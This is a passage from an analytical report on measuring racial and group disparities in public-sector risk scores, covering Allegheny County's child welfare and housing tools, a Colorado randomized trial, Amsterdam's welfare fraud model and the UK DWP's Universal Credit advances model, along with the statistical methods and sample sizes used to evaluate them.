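The Stanford evaluators had only 19 months of records from before the launch, a short period for judging whether a racial gap was already changing. Rittenhouse and colleagues went back six and a half years. In a July 2026 paper in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, they tested whether the racial gaps in investigations and removals narrowed once screeners had the score. Allegheny County has described an earlier version of the paper as independent, although two of its three authors helped build the tool.

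The researchers studied 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, about half of which involved a Black child. Stopping in September 2019 let them follow every referral for about six months before the pandemic. They also left out families who already had an open case, which avoided the rule change that complicated the second Stanford evaluation.

### Difference-in-differences with the screening results

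A difference-in-differences design compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The simplest version needs only four numbers, a before and an after value for each group.

| Share of GPS referrals investigated | Before launch | After launch | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving Black children | 50.9% | 46.9% | −4.0 |
| Involving white children | 40.0% | 39.3% | −0.7 |
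| Racial gap in points | 10.9 | 7.6 | −3.3 |

The gaps and changes come from Rittenhouse and colleagues' unadjusted estimates. The starting rate of 40% is approximated from the overall investigation rate of 44%. The investigation rate fell by 4.0 points for Black children and 0.7 points for white children, narrowing the gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. All of the narrowing came from fewer investigations of Black families, since the rate for white families also fell slightly. This result doesn't fit the objection that the tool merely drew in more white families.

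Researchers usually write the same comparison as a regression:

investigated = *a* + *b* × Black + *c* × After + *d* × (Black × After).

"Black" is 1 for a referral involving a Black child and 0 for one involving only white children, and "After" is 1 from the launch onward. The coefficient *b* is the gap before launch (10.9 points), *c* is the change for white children (−0.7), and *d* is the extra change for Black children (−3.3).

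Rittenhouse and colleagues adjusted the regression for the year, the calendar month, the type of allegation, who made the report, any concern about drugs or alcohol, and the number and ages of the children, because the mix of calls could have changed differently for the two groups. The opioid crisis, for example, mainly affected white communities.

When the researchers also compared only referrals with the same retrospective risk score, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and fell by 3.1 points, or 48%. The fall is about as large as in the unadjusted figures, but the percentage is higher because the initial gap was smaller.

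Most difference-in-differences studies compare people affected by a policy with people it didn't affect. In Allegheny, screeners used the tool for both racial groups, so *d* measures only whether it affected them differently. If the tool had raised both groups' investigation rates by 10 percentage points, *d* would be zero. For this reason, Rittenhouse and colleagues called the design "difference-in-differences-like" in an April 2024 draft.

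The design also assumes that, without the tool, the two rates would have moved in parallel and the gap would have stayed the same.

### The choice of starting year

An earlier draft gives some reason to doubt that assumption. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022) used a later starting date and found no significant change in the overall gap.

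| | 2022 draft | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals studied | January 2015 to December 2020 | January 2010 to September 2019 |
| Screening gap before launch, in points | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Change in the gap | +0.8, not significant | −3.3 |
| Adjusted gap at the highest scores before launch | 9.8 (scores of 19–20) | 9.2 (scores of 18–20) |
| Change in that gap | −9.6 | −6.0 |

The draft's gap of 7.8 points just before the launch is almost the same as the 7.6 points that the 2026 paper implies for the period after the launch. Much of the narrowing may therefore have happened before the county introduced the tool. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers revised their data between versions and the draft included most of the first year of the pandemic.

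When De-Arteaga and colleagues revised their study in 2022, they also used data starting in January 2015. In those data, staff investigated 68% of referrals involving Black children and 59% of other referrals before the tool's launch. Afterward, staff investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine points.

Some evidence also supports the 2026 result. It holds when the data start in 2013, and Rittenhouse and colleagues saw no consistent trend in the gap before the launch. But their quarterly estimates are noisy. The gap happened to be small in the spring of 2016, the last full quarter before the launch, and the tool appears to have had no effect when later quarters are compared with that one. Their annual estimates show a sharp drop in 2016, but staff worked without the tool for the first seven months of that year.

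In later years, the overall gap partly rebounded. Screeners may have gradually returned to their old habits, or something unrelated to the tool may have widened the gap again. Either way, an agency that measured the gap only in the first year could easily overestimate the lasting effect.

### The high-risk default

The evidence is stronger for referrals with the highest scores. Before the launch, among referrals that would have scored 18 to 20, staff were 9.2 percentage points more likely to investigate those involving Black children, after adjustment for the type of call. That gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%, and stayed lower through 2019. It also fell at lower scores, but by less.

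Most referrals in this band are investigated by default, so staff have less room to treat similar families differently. This is probably why the gap fell most here. The Stanford evaluators found the same pattern in a later period, and the 2022 draft found it even though its data start in 2015. De-Arteaga and colleagues also estimated a narrower gap for referrals with the "mandatory" flag, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

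In their 2022 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues observed that the tool seemed to have increased investigations of high-scoring white families. The gap at the top of the scale therefore seems to have narrowed at least partly through more investigations of white families, while the overall gap seems to have narrowed through fewer investigations of Black families.

The band of 18 to 20 doesn't match the default exactly because it is based on the retrospective scores, whereas screeners before July 2019 saw scores from earlier models. Some referrals in the band never triggered the default, so the estimate probably understates the default's effect on those that did.

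### Removals, with CPS referrals as controls

For removals, the researchers could use CPS referrals as a comparison group. If courts or caseworkers had changed how they treated Black families in general, the racial gap after CPS referrals should have changed too. Subtracting that change from the change in the gap after GPS referrals gives a better estimate of the tool's effect. The 2024 draft called this a "triple difference" because it compares two racial groups, two periods and two types of referral.

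| Racial gap in removals within three months, unadjusted | Before launch | After launch | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS referrals | 3.9 | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| CPS referrals | 2.9 | 2.7 | −0.2 |

The GPS gap narrowed by 1.6 points more than the CPS gap, before rounding. After adjusting for the details of each referral, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced a 3.5-point gap by 1.7 points, or 48%. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change.

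Without the CPS comparison, the estimated fall was 1.9 points and clearly significant. Adding the comparison barely changed the estimate but made it much less certain, partly because the county had deleted its CPS records from before 2015. An agency planning a similar study should keep records of decisions the tool can't influence.

Investigators don't see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families were investigated. In the unadjusted figures, the rate of removal within three months of a GPS referral fell by 1.4 percentage points for Black children and rose by 0.5 points for white children. This may be because staff sent more white families with serious problems to investigation, and fewer Black families with such problems.

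The 2022 draft also reported that, among GPS families under investigation, racial gaps in case openings and removals had already narrowed sharply in the months before the tool's launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledged that this violated the assumption behind a simple before-and-after comparison and added the CPS controls partly for that reason. The controls solve the problem only if whatever caused the earlier narrowing also affected CPS cases. County officials knew of no policy change in those months that applied only to GPS referrals.

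Second, the effect faded. Among investigated families, the estimated reduction in the removal gap was 3.4 points at three months and 4.0 at six, but at 24 months it was only 1.3 and not statistically significant. The tool may have brought forward some removals of white children, or delayed some removals of Black children, without much changing how many children were eventually removed. The 2026 paper tests the removal gap only at three months, so it can't show whether the reduction lasted.

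### Unwarranted disparity

A racial gap may reflect real differences in the danger children face, and narrowing such a gap would not be an improvement. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the unwarranted disparity, which is the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

In the first section's invented table of 200 referrals, the racial gap was 13 points among endangered children and 19 points among the rest. A quarter of all the children were in danger, so the average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is

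0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 19 ≈ 18 points.

About 18 points of the 20-point raw gap would therefore be unwarranted.

As a proxy for danger, the researchers counted a child as having potential for maltreatment if the child, left at home, would enter foster care within six months. For children whom staff screened out, the records show whether this happened. But if a child entered foster care straight after an investigation, nobody can know what would have happened had the child stayed at home.

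The researchers dealt with this by calculating a range. At one extreme, they assumed that all the children removed after an investigation would have come to harm at home, and at the other, that none would have. They let this share differ by race, tried 100 combinations between the extremes, and reported the lowest and highest results.

The unwarranted disparity fell from between 8.8 and 10.4 percentage points before the launch to between 6.2 and 7.2 afterward. It was largest at scores of 18 to 20, where it also fell the most. The ranges don't overlap, which is encouraging, but they reflect different assumptions about unknown outcomes and are not confidence intervals.

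The proxy may also overstate how much of the gap is unwarranted. Only about 5% of GPS referrals lead to a removal within three months, so nearly all children count as having no potential for maltreatment, including many whose families have serious problems that don't lead to foster care. If such problems were more common among reported Black families, part of the remaining gap would be justified. But if courts remove Black children too readily, the proxy overstates the danger to them, and the unwarranted gap is larger than it appears.

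Even a perfect screening tool could remove only part of the unfairness in foster care. Rittenhouse and colleagues adapted their method from a Michigan study by the economist Jason Baron and colleagues. Baron's team found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. They attributed at most 19% of this disparity to call screeners.

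### Did decisions improve for both groups?

Rittenhouse and colleagues also concluded that the tool improved welfare for both Black and white children. Their evidence is that apparent false negatives and false positives both became less common. They defined a false negative as a screened-out referral followed by a removal within six months. They used two definitions of a false positive, which appear in the second and third rows.

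| Per 1,000 GPS referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigated, no removal | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, no allegation substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

False negatives fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The difference in percentages is somewhat misleading, because both groups had about three fewer false negatives per 1,000 referrals. The evidence is weaker for Black children. Their *p*-value of 0.047 came from a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A standard two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

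Both kinds of false positive also fell. This matters because an agency can always reduce false negatives by investigating more families, but that usually produces more false positives.

#### A possible general decline in removals

The researchers used CPS referrals to check whether wider trends could explain the results. Investigations without a removal became more common after CPS referrals but less common after GPS referrals, which the researchers found reassuring.

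But the CPS figures also imply that removals fell, since the county investigates essentially all CPS referrals and investigations without a removal rose. The published rates imply that removals within six months of a CPS referral fell from 5.8% to 4.3% for white children and from 10.7% to 8.6% for Black children. These declines of about 25% and 20% are at least as large in percentage terms as the declines in false negatives. If the county was removing fewer children in general, false negatives would have fallen even if screeners had made no better decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues do not discuss or test this inference, which rests on their published rates.

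There is evidence against this explanation too. False negatives fell mainly among high-risk referrals, where the default sent more families to investigation, and changed little at lower scores. We would expect this pattern if the tool was catching cases screeners had missed. However, removals are rare at lower scores, so a general decline would be harder to see there.

The paper's three-month figures also show no general decline in removals. Without adjustment, removals within three months of a CPS referral rose by 0.3 points for Black children and 0.5 points for white children. It would be odd for removals to rise slightly within three months yet fall by a fifth or more within six, so the two sets of figures may not cover the same referrals. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the tool seems a likely cause of at least part of the fall in false negatives, but how much it contributed is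 unclear.

The figures for substantiated allegations call for similar caution. The share of CPS referrals with a substantiated allegation fell by more than 40% in both racial groups, and the tool is very unlikely to have caused this. Investigators may have changed how they recorded their findings, which could also have affected the GPS figures.

#### More investigations of high-risk families

The improvement in false positives was uneven. Investigations without a removal became less common at low and medium scores but more common at high scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefits probably outweigh this drawback, since missing a child in serious danger is worse than an unnecessary investigation, and high-risk families may get useful services even if no removal follows. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey found that children just above the default threshold had fewer injuries, which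 supports this argument. But they also found that more of the parents went to jail, which suggests that investigations can do harm. The 2026 paper doesn't measure how families experienced the investigations.

### Differences among screeners

To see whether screeners became more consistent, Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap for each of 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 referrals both before and after the launch. Several screeners had very large gaps before the launch. Afterward, the gaps were more alike, with about a fifth of the earlier variance.

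The first Stanford evaluation found no significant change among 11 screeners, each with at least 350 referrals in both periods. The larger group represents the office more fully, but some of its members handled so few referrals that chance alone could have produced large gaps.

If a screener handles *n* referrals, half involving Black children and half white children, and investigates about half of each group, the standard error of that screener's racial gap in investigation rates is roughly 1/√*n*. With 20 referrals, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, so an even-handed screener could easily appear to have a gap of 20 or 30 points in either direction. With 350, it is about 5 points.

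The amount of noise could also have changed over time. A screener who started in early 2016 might have handled 25 referrals before the launch and 500 after it. That screener's measured gap would probably move closer to the office average even if their behavior stayed the same. If several of the 29 screeners were like this, the spread would shrink even if the tool had no effect. The test that Rittenhouse and colleagues used compares the two variances directly and doesn't separate real differences from this kind of noise.

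A better test would give more weight to screeners with more referrals and subtract the spread expected from chance. The default rule could plausibly have made screeners more consistent, but neither study provides strong evidence either way.

### How a skewed score can narrow a gap

The ACLU auditors found that the tool would label a much larger share of Black households high risk, and that some of the difference came from design choices that added little accuracy. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps in real decisions narrowed after the launch, at least at the highest scores. These findings are compatible because a racial gap in investigations has two sources. Black families may get high scores more often, and staff may treat Black and white families with the same scores differently. A default rule can reduce the second without changing the first.

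Imagine 100 Black families and 100 white families, with 20 in each group in serious danger. A skewed tool flags 30 of the Black families and 20 of the white families.

Before the tool arrives, staff investigate 21 of the 30 Black families and 10 of the 20 white families it would have flagged. They investigate 40% of the other Black families and 30% of the other white families. The county then introduces a default rule, and staff investigate 80% of flagged families in both groups but treat everyone else as before.

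| | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 49 | 34 | 15 |
| With the skewed tool | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| With a tool that flags 20 families in each group | 48 | 40 | 8 |

The skewed tool narrows the gap from 15 families to 12, because its default rule results in less racial disparity than the staff's own decisions did. A tool that flagged equal numbers would have narrowed it to 8. In a case like this, the county's claim of an improvement and the auditors' criticism of the design would both be correct. The skewed tool also leads staff to investigate three more Black families than before, even though the gap narrows.

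The real score may be skewed in more than one way, and a narrower gap in decisions doesn't rule out any of them. One concern is that biased reporting pushes up Black children's scores over time, since earlier referrals count toward later scores. In the 2022 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues tracked children who were first reported in 2015 and later reported again. White children's average scores rose faster than Black children's, which is evidence against this concern but doesn't show whether the scores were fair to begin with.

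The same tool could widen the gap in a different county. Suppose staff there had already been investigating half of the families the tool would flag, whatever their race, and treated everyone else as in the example. Before the launch, they would have investigated 43 Black families and 34 white families, a gap of 9. With the skewed tool and the same default rule, they would investigate 52 Black families and 40 white families, a gap of 12.

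## The same tests on other public-sector risk scores

Another agency may be able to use the Allegheny evaluations' methods even if its results differ. Researchers have tried versions of them on another child welfare score, a housing score and two scores for detecting welfare fraud.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Most estimates of the AFST's effect compare the years before and after its launch, but other things also changed over that period. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided that problem in *Better Together?* (last updated February 2026) by hiding a similar score for randomly chosen families. They ran the trial in a Colorado county that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County. Vaithianathan and colleagues built the score, and Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research program that includes the trial.

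Like the AFST, the Colorado model uses LASSO to predict removal within two years and gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Unlike Version 2 of the AFST, it does not use the current allegation, and no score triggers a default decision.

Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. After someone read out the caller's account, a worker looked up the score. The 17-month trial began in November 2020. The first time a household came up, the software randomly assigned it to one of two groups. Teams saw every child's score, with the highest emphasized, for households in one group and no scores for households in the other. A family reported again stayed in its original group. Another Colorado trial randomized teams by day instead, so teams were more likely to see a family's score at least once if it had several reports, which blurs the comparison.

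The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (*p* = 0.068). Their score on an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). Teams investigated about 30% of children in both groups, so a higher investigation rate doesn't explain these differences.

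These results are encouraging but not overwhelming, because the injury result misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and the index only just meets it. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not a way of combining them. A technical problem provided a useful check. The team tried and failed to look up the score for 11% of the children assigned to the score group, and those children fared about as well as children in the group without scores.

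#### Only 170 Black children

The evidence on racial gaps is much weaker, because fewer than 4% of the children were Black and the county did not know the race of many others. Without the score, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. Access to the score lowered the investigation rate for Black children by 13 points, but the estimate is imprecise.

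Most of the change came from children in the lower half of the risk scale. Without the score, Black children in that half were 60 percentage points more likely than others to face an investigation. With the score, the two groups were investigated at similar rates. The smallest group behind these figures may have had as few as 23 children. They could have come from only about ten households, since the average referral in the trial listed 2.24 children.

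The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a 2022 draft of the trial paper as showing a 50% cut in the racial gap in investigations and a 56% cut in the gap in injury hospitalizations. These results are much firmer than those in the current version, where Grimon and Mills write that the reductions in health disparities are not statistically distinguishable from zero. They explain that a software command had wrongly produced a highly significant result in earlier versions.

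#### Why teams did better with the score

Teams that could see the scores did not investigate high-scoring children more often than teams that could not, but they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team could see the scores, compared with 6% when it could not. Children whose referrals the teams closed also had somewhat less harm recorded by hospitals afterward if the team had seen a score.

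Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for what the score did not cover, such as the current allegation. The teams' notes give this some support. Teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody in 4.1 percentage points more cases, and used words about timing, such as "new" and "prior", in 4.3 points more. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have prompted teams to think about family history.

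This mechanism differs from the likely one in Allegheny, where racial gaps narrowed most among families covered by the default rule. The trial could not test such a rule directly. But among children who scored 20 and whose referrals the teams closed, later hospital harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average without the score and 0.1 with it (*p* = 0.070). If that difference is real, it suggests that a default rule would have caught little harm that teams using the score missed.

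Grimon and Mills also estimated the effect of automatically investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. The gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income would all have been wider than when staff used the score alongside their own judgment, although some of these estimates are imprecise. The 2022 comparison of Allegheny's staff with the score alone had a similar result.

A randomized trial relies less on an agency's old records than any other method here. The agency needs software that can hide the score and enough families in each group to compare. The Colorado trial took place entirely during the pandemic, but the pandemic affected families with and without scores alike.

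### Housing, where a high score brings help

A high AFST score can lead to a family being investigated, while a high score on the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) raises a homeless person's priority for supportive housing. A group is therefore at a disadvantage under the AHA if its scores are too low.

The county introduced the AHA in August 2020 to replace the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many US homelessness agencies used to rank people by need. The VI-SPDAT interview took about 45 minutes and included questions about drug use and mental health. The AHA instead uses county records to predict three events over the next 12 months: a jail stay, a Medicaid-funded hospital stay for behavioral health, and four or more Medicaid-funded emergency room visits. It combines the predictions into a score from 1 to 10.

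*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the switch narrowed the racial gap in access to housing programs. The research team included Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, and Chouldechova, who had advised on it. They studied 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. Like Rittenhouse and colleagues, they calculated the new score retrospectively for people assessed before the launch.

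| Enrolled with a housing provider | Black clients | White clients | White rate minus Black rate, in points | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AHA | 14.5% | 17.6% | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| After the AHA | 19.5% | 23.3% | 3.8 | 0.84 |

The gap grew slightly in points but shrank slightly as a ratio. After adjusting for age, disability, veteran status and other factors, Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the changes for Black and white clients.

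That is weak evidence that the tool had no effect on the gap. The standard error of the change, roughly calculated from the published rates, is about 2 points, so the data are compatible with the gap widening by almost 5 points or narrowing by more than 3, which would have closed it.

#### People with too little data

The study is more useful for showing where the enrollment gap came from. On the old questionnaire, which ran from 1 to 16, white clients averaged 8.4 and Black clients 7.5. Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to enroll, so the gap came at least partly from the scores. Under the AHA, Black clients scored slightly higher than white clients, 7.1 to 6.6, so the county could have expected the gap to close.

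The AHA model can't produce a reliable score for people with little history in the county's records. For them, staff use a fallback survey built from the old questionnaire, and the software takes the higher of the two scores. Staff gave the survey to 24.5% of white clients and 11.8% of Black clients. Among those who took it, 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients enrolled with a provider. Among clients whom staff ranked by AHA score, Black and white clients enrolled at similar rates.

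Only 399 people took the survey, so these figures are uncertain. White clients were also more likely to be chronically homeless, which can give a person priority. Adjusting for such factors made the racial difference statistically insignificant, though mainly because the estimate became less precise.

An audit of the model alone would have missed the problem. Before the launch, the county had commissioned such an audit from the consulting firm Eticas, which found that the models worked consistently across racial groups. A disparity test has to include everyone who enters the process, even those who get a fallback score or no score. This also applies to the AFST, which leaves some families without a score.

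Other parts of the Allegheny research are harder to repeat in housing. Strict eligibility rules limit how far staff can move a person up the waiting list, so there are fewer overrides to study. The county also had no comparison group in housing like the CPS referrals, which the screening tool could not affect. It launched the AHA during the pandemic, when it was quickly changing its programs to reduce homelessness. Cheng and colleagues could not find a study design that would fully separate the AHA's effects from the effects of those changes.

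### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Welfare fraud scores, like the AFST, help staff decide whom to investigate, and a needless investigation can do harm. In Amsterdam, investigators may ask for bank statements or visit an applicant's home. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

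Amsterdam first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how specialists re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Agencies rarely collect new outcomes like this before a launch, and Allegheny's developers had to rely on old records of child removals.

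Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained results by group and calculated several measures of fairness for the original model. A flagged application counted as "wrongly flagged" if staff later judged that it did not merit investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
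| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. On the last, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures conflict for the same reason as in the first section's invented referrals. The published rates imply that staff judged about 60% of these non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of that difference would be bias in the outcome itself.

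The city chose the second measure so that needless investigations would fall evenly across groups. It also applied that measure to its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. Replacing the caseworkers with that model would have shifted needless investigations from one set of people to another.

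To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among applications that had not merited investigation. On the test data, this almost removed the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups, but it increased the difference between full-time parents and other applicants.

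#### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on live applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants.

The cause is unclear because the model screened every application during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. If caseworkers had kept screening a random half of the applications, the city could have seen whether the new pattern came from the model or from who applied that summer.

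Accounts of the pilot's results also differ. The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam describes fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, but calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the chance that an investigation would find something. It also noted that the city could not fully reproduce its earlier figures.

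In November 2023 the responsible alderman stopped the project because the city could not be certain it would prevent unintended discrimination, and the city council later agreed. No statistical test can provide that certainty, and the AFST would not meet that standard either.

The figures the city shared cover gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, but not race. *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry on Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, also mentions country of birth. Neither citizenship nor country of birth identifies Dutch citizens born in the Netherlands to immigrant parents, so a bias against them could go unnoticed.

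The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes a pre-pilot finding that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Agencies should date such results and update them after launch.

### The UK's checks on benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. A new claimant can request an advance to cover the wait for the first regular payment. The model labels some requests high risk, and a member of staff then decides whether to pay.

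For years, outsiders could learn little about how the model treated different groups. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticizes the department for mentioning a fairness analysis without publishing its results. Public Law Project later obtained a February 2024 analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

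DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is a fuller assessment, covering requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares groups on two ratios. The first is how often the model flagged a group's requests, relative to those of a comparison group. The second is how often staff refused the flagged requests. The department counts each refusal as a correct flag.

| Group | Compared with | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of refusal rates after a flag | DWP's reading |
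|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

DWP treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, which is a weak standard. The model flagged couples almost as often as single claimants, but staff refused couples' flagged requests only about a quarter as often. The department called this consistent because both ratios are below 1. But if staff refused more than about 21% of the flagged requests from single claimants, couples were more likely than single claimants to be flagged by mistake. The assessment gives only ratios, so readers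 can't check whether the refusal rate was that high.

The model would also look worse on nationality under Amsterdam's measure. It flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and those flags were no more accurate, so non-UK nationals were at least about 2.3 times as likely to get a flag that did not lead to a refusal.

The UK process improves on Allegheny's in one respect, because staff also review a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk. DWP doesn't tell them which requests the model flagged. The random sample reduces the selective labels problem because DWP can use it to learn how much fraud the model misses. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection at finding fraud, but it does not break down missed fraud by group.

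#### Groups the department could not test

UK equality law protects nine characteristics, and the department could test only age, which it calculates from dates of birth. Claimants can answer questions about the others, but fewer than 70% of those whom the model flagged had given usable answers, and the department does not analyze data below that level. The assessment therefore has no results on sex, disability, religion or race, and most of the Allegheny research is about race. The department also checked nationality, couple status and reported illness, but it warns against using them as substitutes for protected characteristics.

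The 70% rule guards against misleading results, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But a low response rate can then keep a disparity hidden indefinitely. The department could ask a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants to complete the questions and focus on getting nearly all of them to reply.

DWP decided to keep using the model and retrain it, citing "minimal concerns of discrimination". It stressed that staff make every decision and that a flag typically delays a legitimate payment by one day. The UK model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, while Amsterdam had stopped its model after finding a 22% difference between women and men in wrongful flags. A one-day delay is less intrusive than a home visit, which may justify some of the difference between the two decisions, but the two governments also demanded very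 different levels of proof.

The IMA, a UK body that monitors citizens' rights, looked into the DWP's treatment of some nationalities and closed the matter without further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The DWP is meanwhile extending the approach by testing a model to choose existing claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Tests of that model could have the same gaps unless more claimants answer the equality questions.

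### How many cases a test needs

An agency with good records may still have too few cases to tell whether a gap changed. Suppose it wants to compare investigation rates for two racial groups before and after a launch, as a difference-in-differences design does. That gives four cells. If each has *n* referrals and an investigation rate of about *p*, the variance of each rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The change in the gap combines all four rates, so their variances add up, and

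standard error = √[4*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs *d* to be about 2.8 standard errors. That figure is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.8² × 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in Allegheny narrowed by 3.3 points, with an overall investigation rate of 44%. Detecting a change of that size takes

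*n* = 7.84 × 4 × 0.44 × 0.56 / 0.033² ≈ 7,100 referrals per cell,

or about 28,400 in all. Allegheny handles about 8,000 eligible referrals a year, so it would need roughly three and a half years of data, split evenly around the launch. Ideally, it would change no other major rule during that time. A county with a tenth as many referrals would need 35 years.

Some common complications raise the number further.

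| Situation | Total referrals needed |
|---|---|
| Four equal cells, 3.3-point change | 28,400 |
| The real change is half as large | 113,600 |
| The agency adds an equally large comparison group that the tool can't affect | 113,600 |
| One racial group makes up only 4% of referrals | About 185,000 |

The third row assumes the same rate in both sets of cases. Subtracting the change in a comparison group doubles the variance, so each cell must be twice as large, and there are twice as many cells. This helps explain why the estimate of the AFST's effect on removals became much less certain once Rittenhouse and colleagues added CPS referrals. All of these totals are somewhat too low because the formula treats every referral as independent, although many concern the same families.

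The Colorado trial had 170 Black children, so by the same arithmetic it could reliably detect only a change of about 20 points or more in the racial gap in investigations. That minimum rises once we allow for siblings who share a decision. The housing study could reliably detect only a change of about 6 points or more, nearly twice the gap it was studying. The UK's department has more than a million advances a year but too few usable answers about race.

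Small agencies can still measure the gap, which takes far fewer cases than measuring a change in it. At the same investigation rate, fewer than 400 referrals per group are enough to detect a 10-point gap. Several counties that use the same tool and rules could also pool their data to study changes in the gap.

### What the records need to contain

A full test needs enough cases and four kinds of data. The first is group labels for nearly everyone, including people without a score. The second is a baseline showing how staff made decisions before the tool launched, preferably with scores calculated retroactively. The third is cases the tool can't influence, which help separate its effect from other changes. A randomized trial can supply both the baseline and these cases. The fourth is a recorded outcome that the people using the score don't control.

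The fraud models have the weakest outcome data because, in both Amsterdam and the UK, staff of the agency that ran the model decided whether a flag was correct. If those staff are harder on one group, a model that flags that group too often will look accurate. The hospital records in the Colorado trial are better outcome data, though they have the same limits as Allegheny's.

| System | Group labels | Pre-launch baseline | Untouched comparison group | Recorded outcome |
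|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFST | Race for most children | Decisions since 2010, with scores added in retrospect | CPS referrals, for later outcomes but not for screening | Removal; hospital injuries in a one-time linkage |
| Colorado child welfare score | Race often missing; 170 Black children | Not needed, because of the random assignment | Households randomly assigned to no score | Hospital visits across the state |
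| Allegheny Housing Assessment | Race; the study covers Black and white single adults | Assessments since 2018, with old scores and retrospective new ones | None | Enrollment with a housing provider, which does not guarantee housing |
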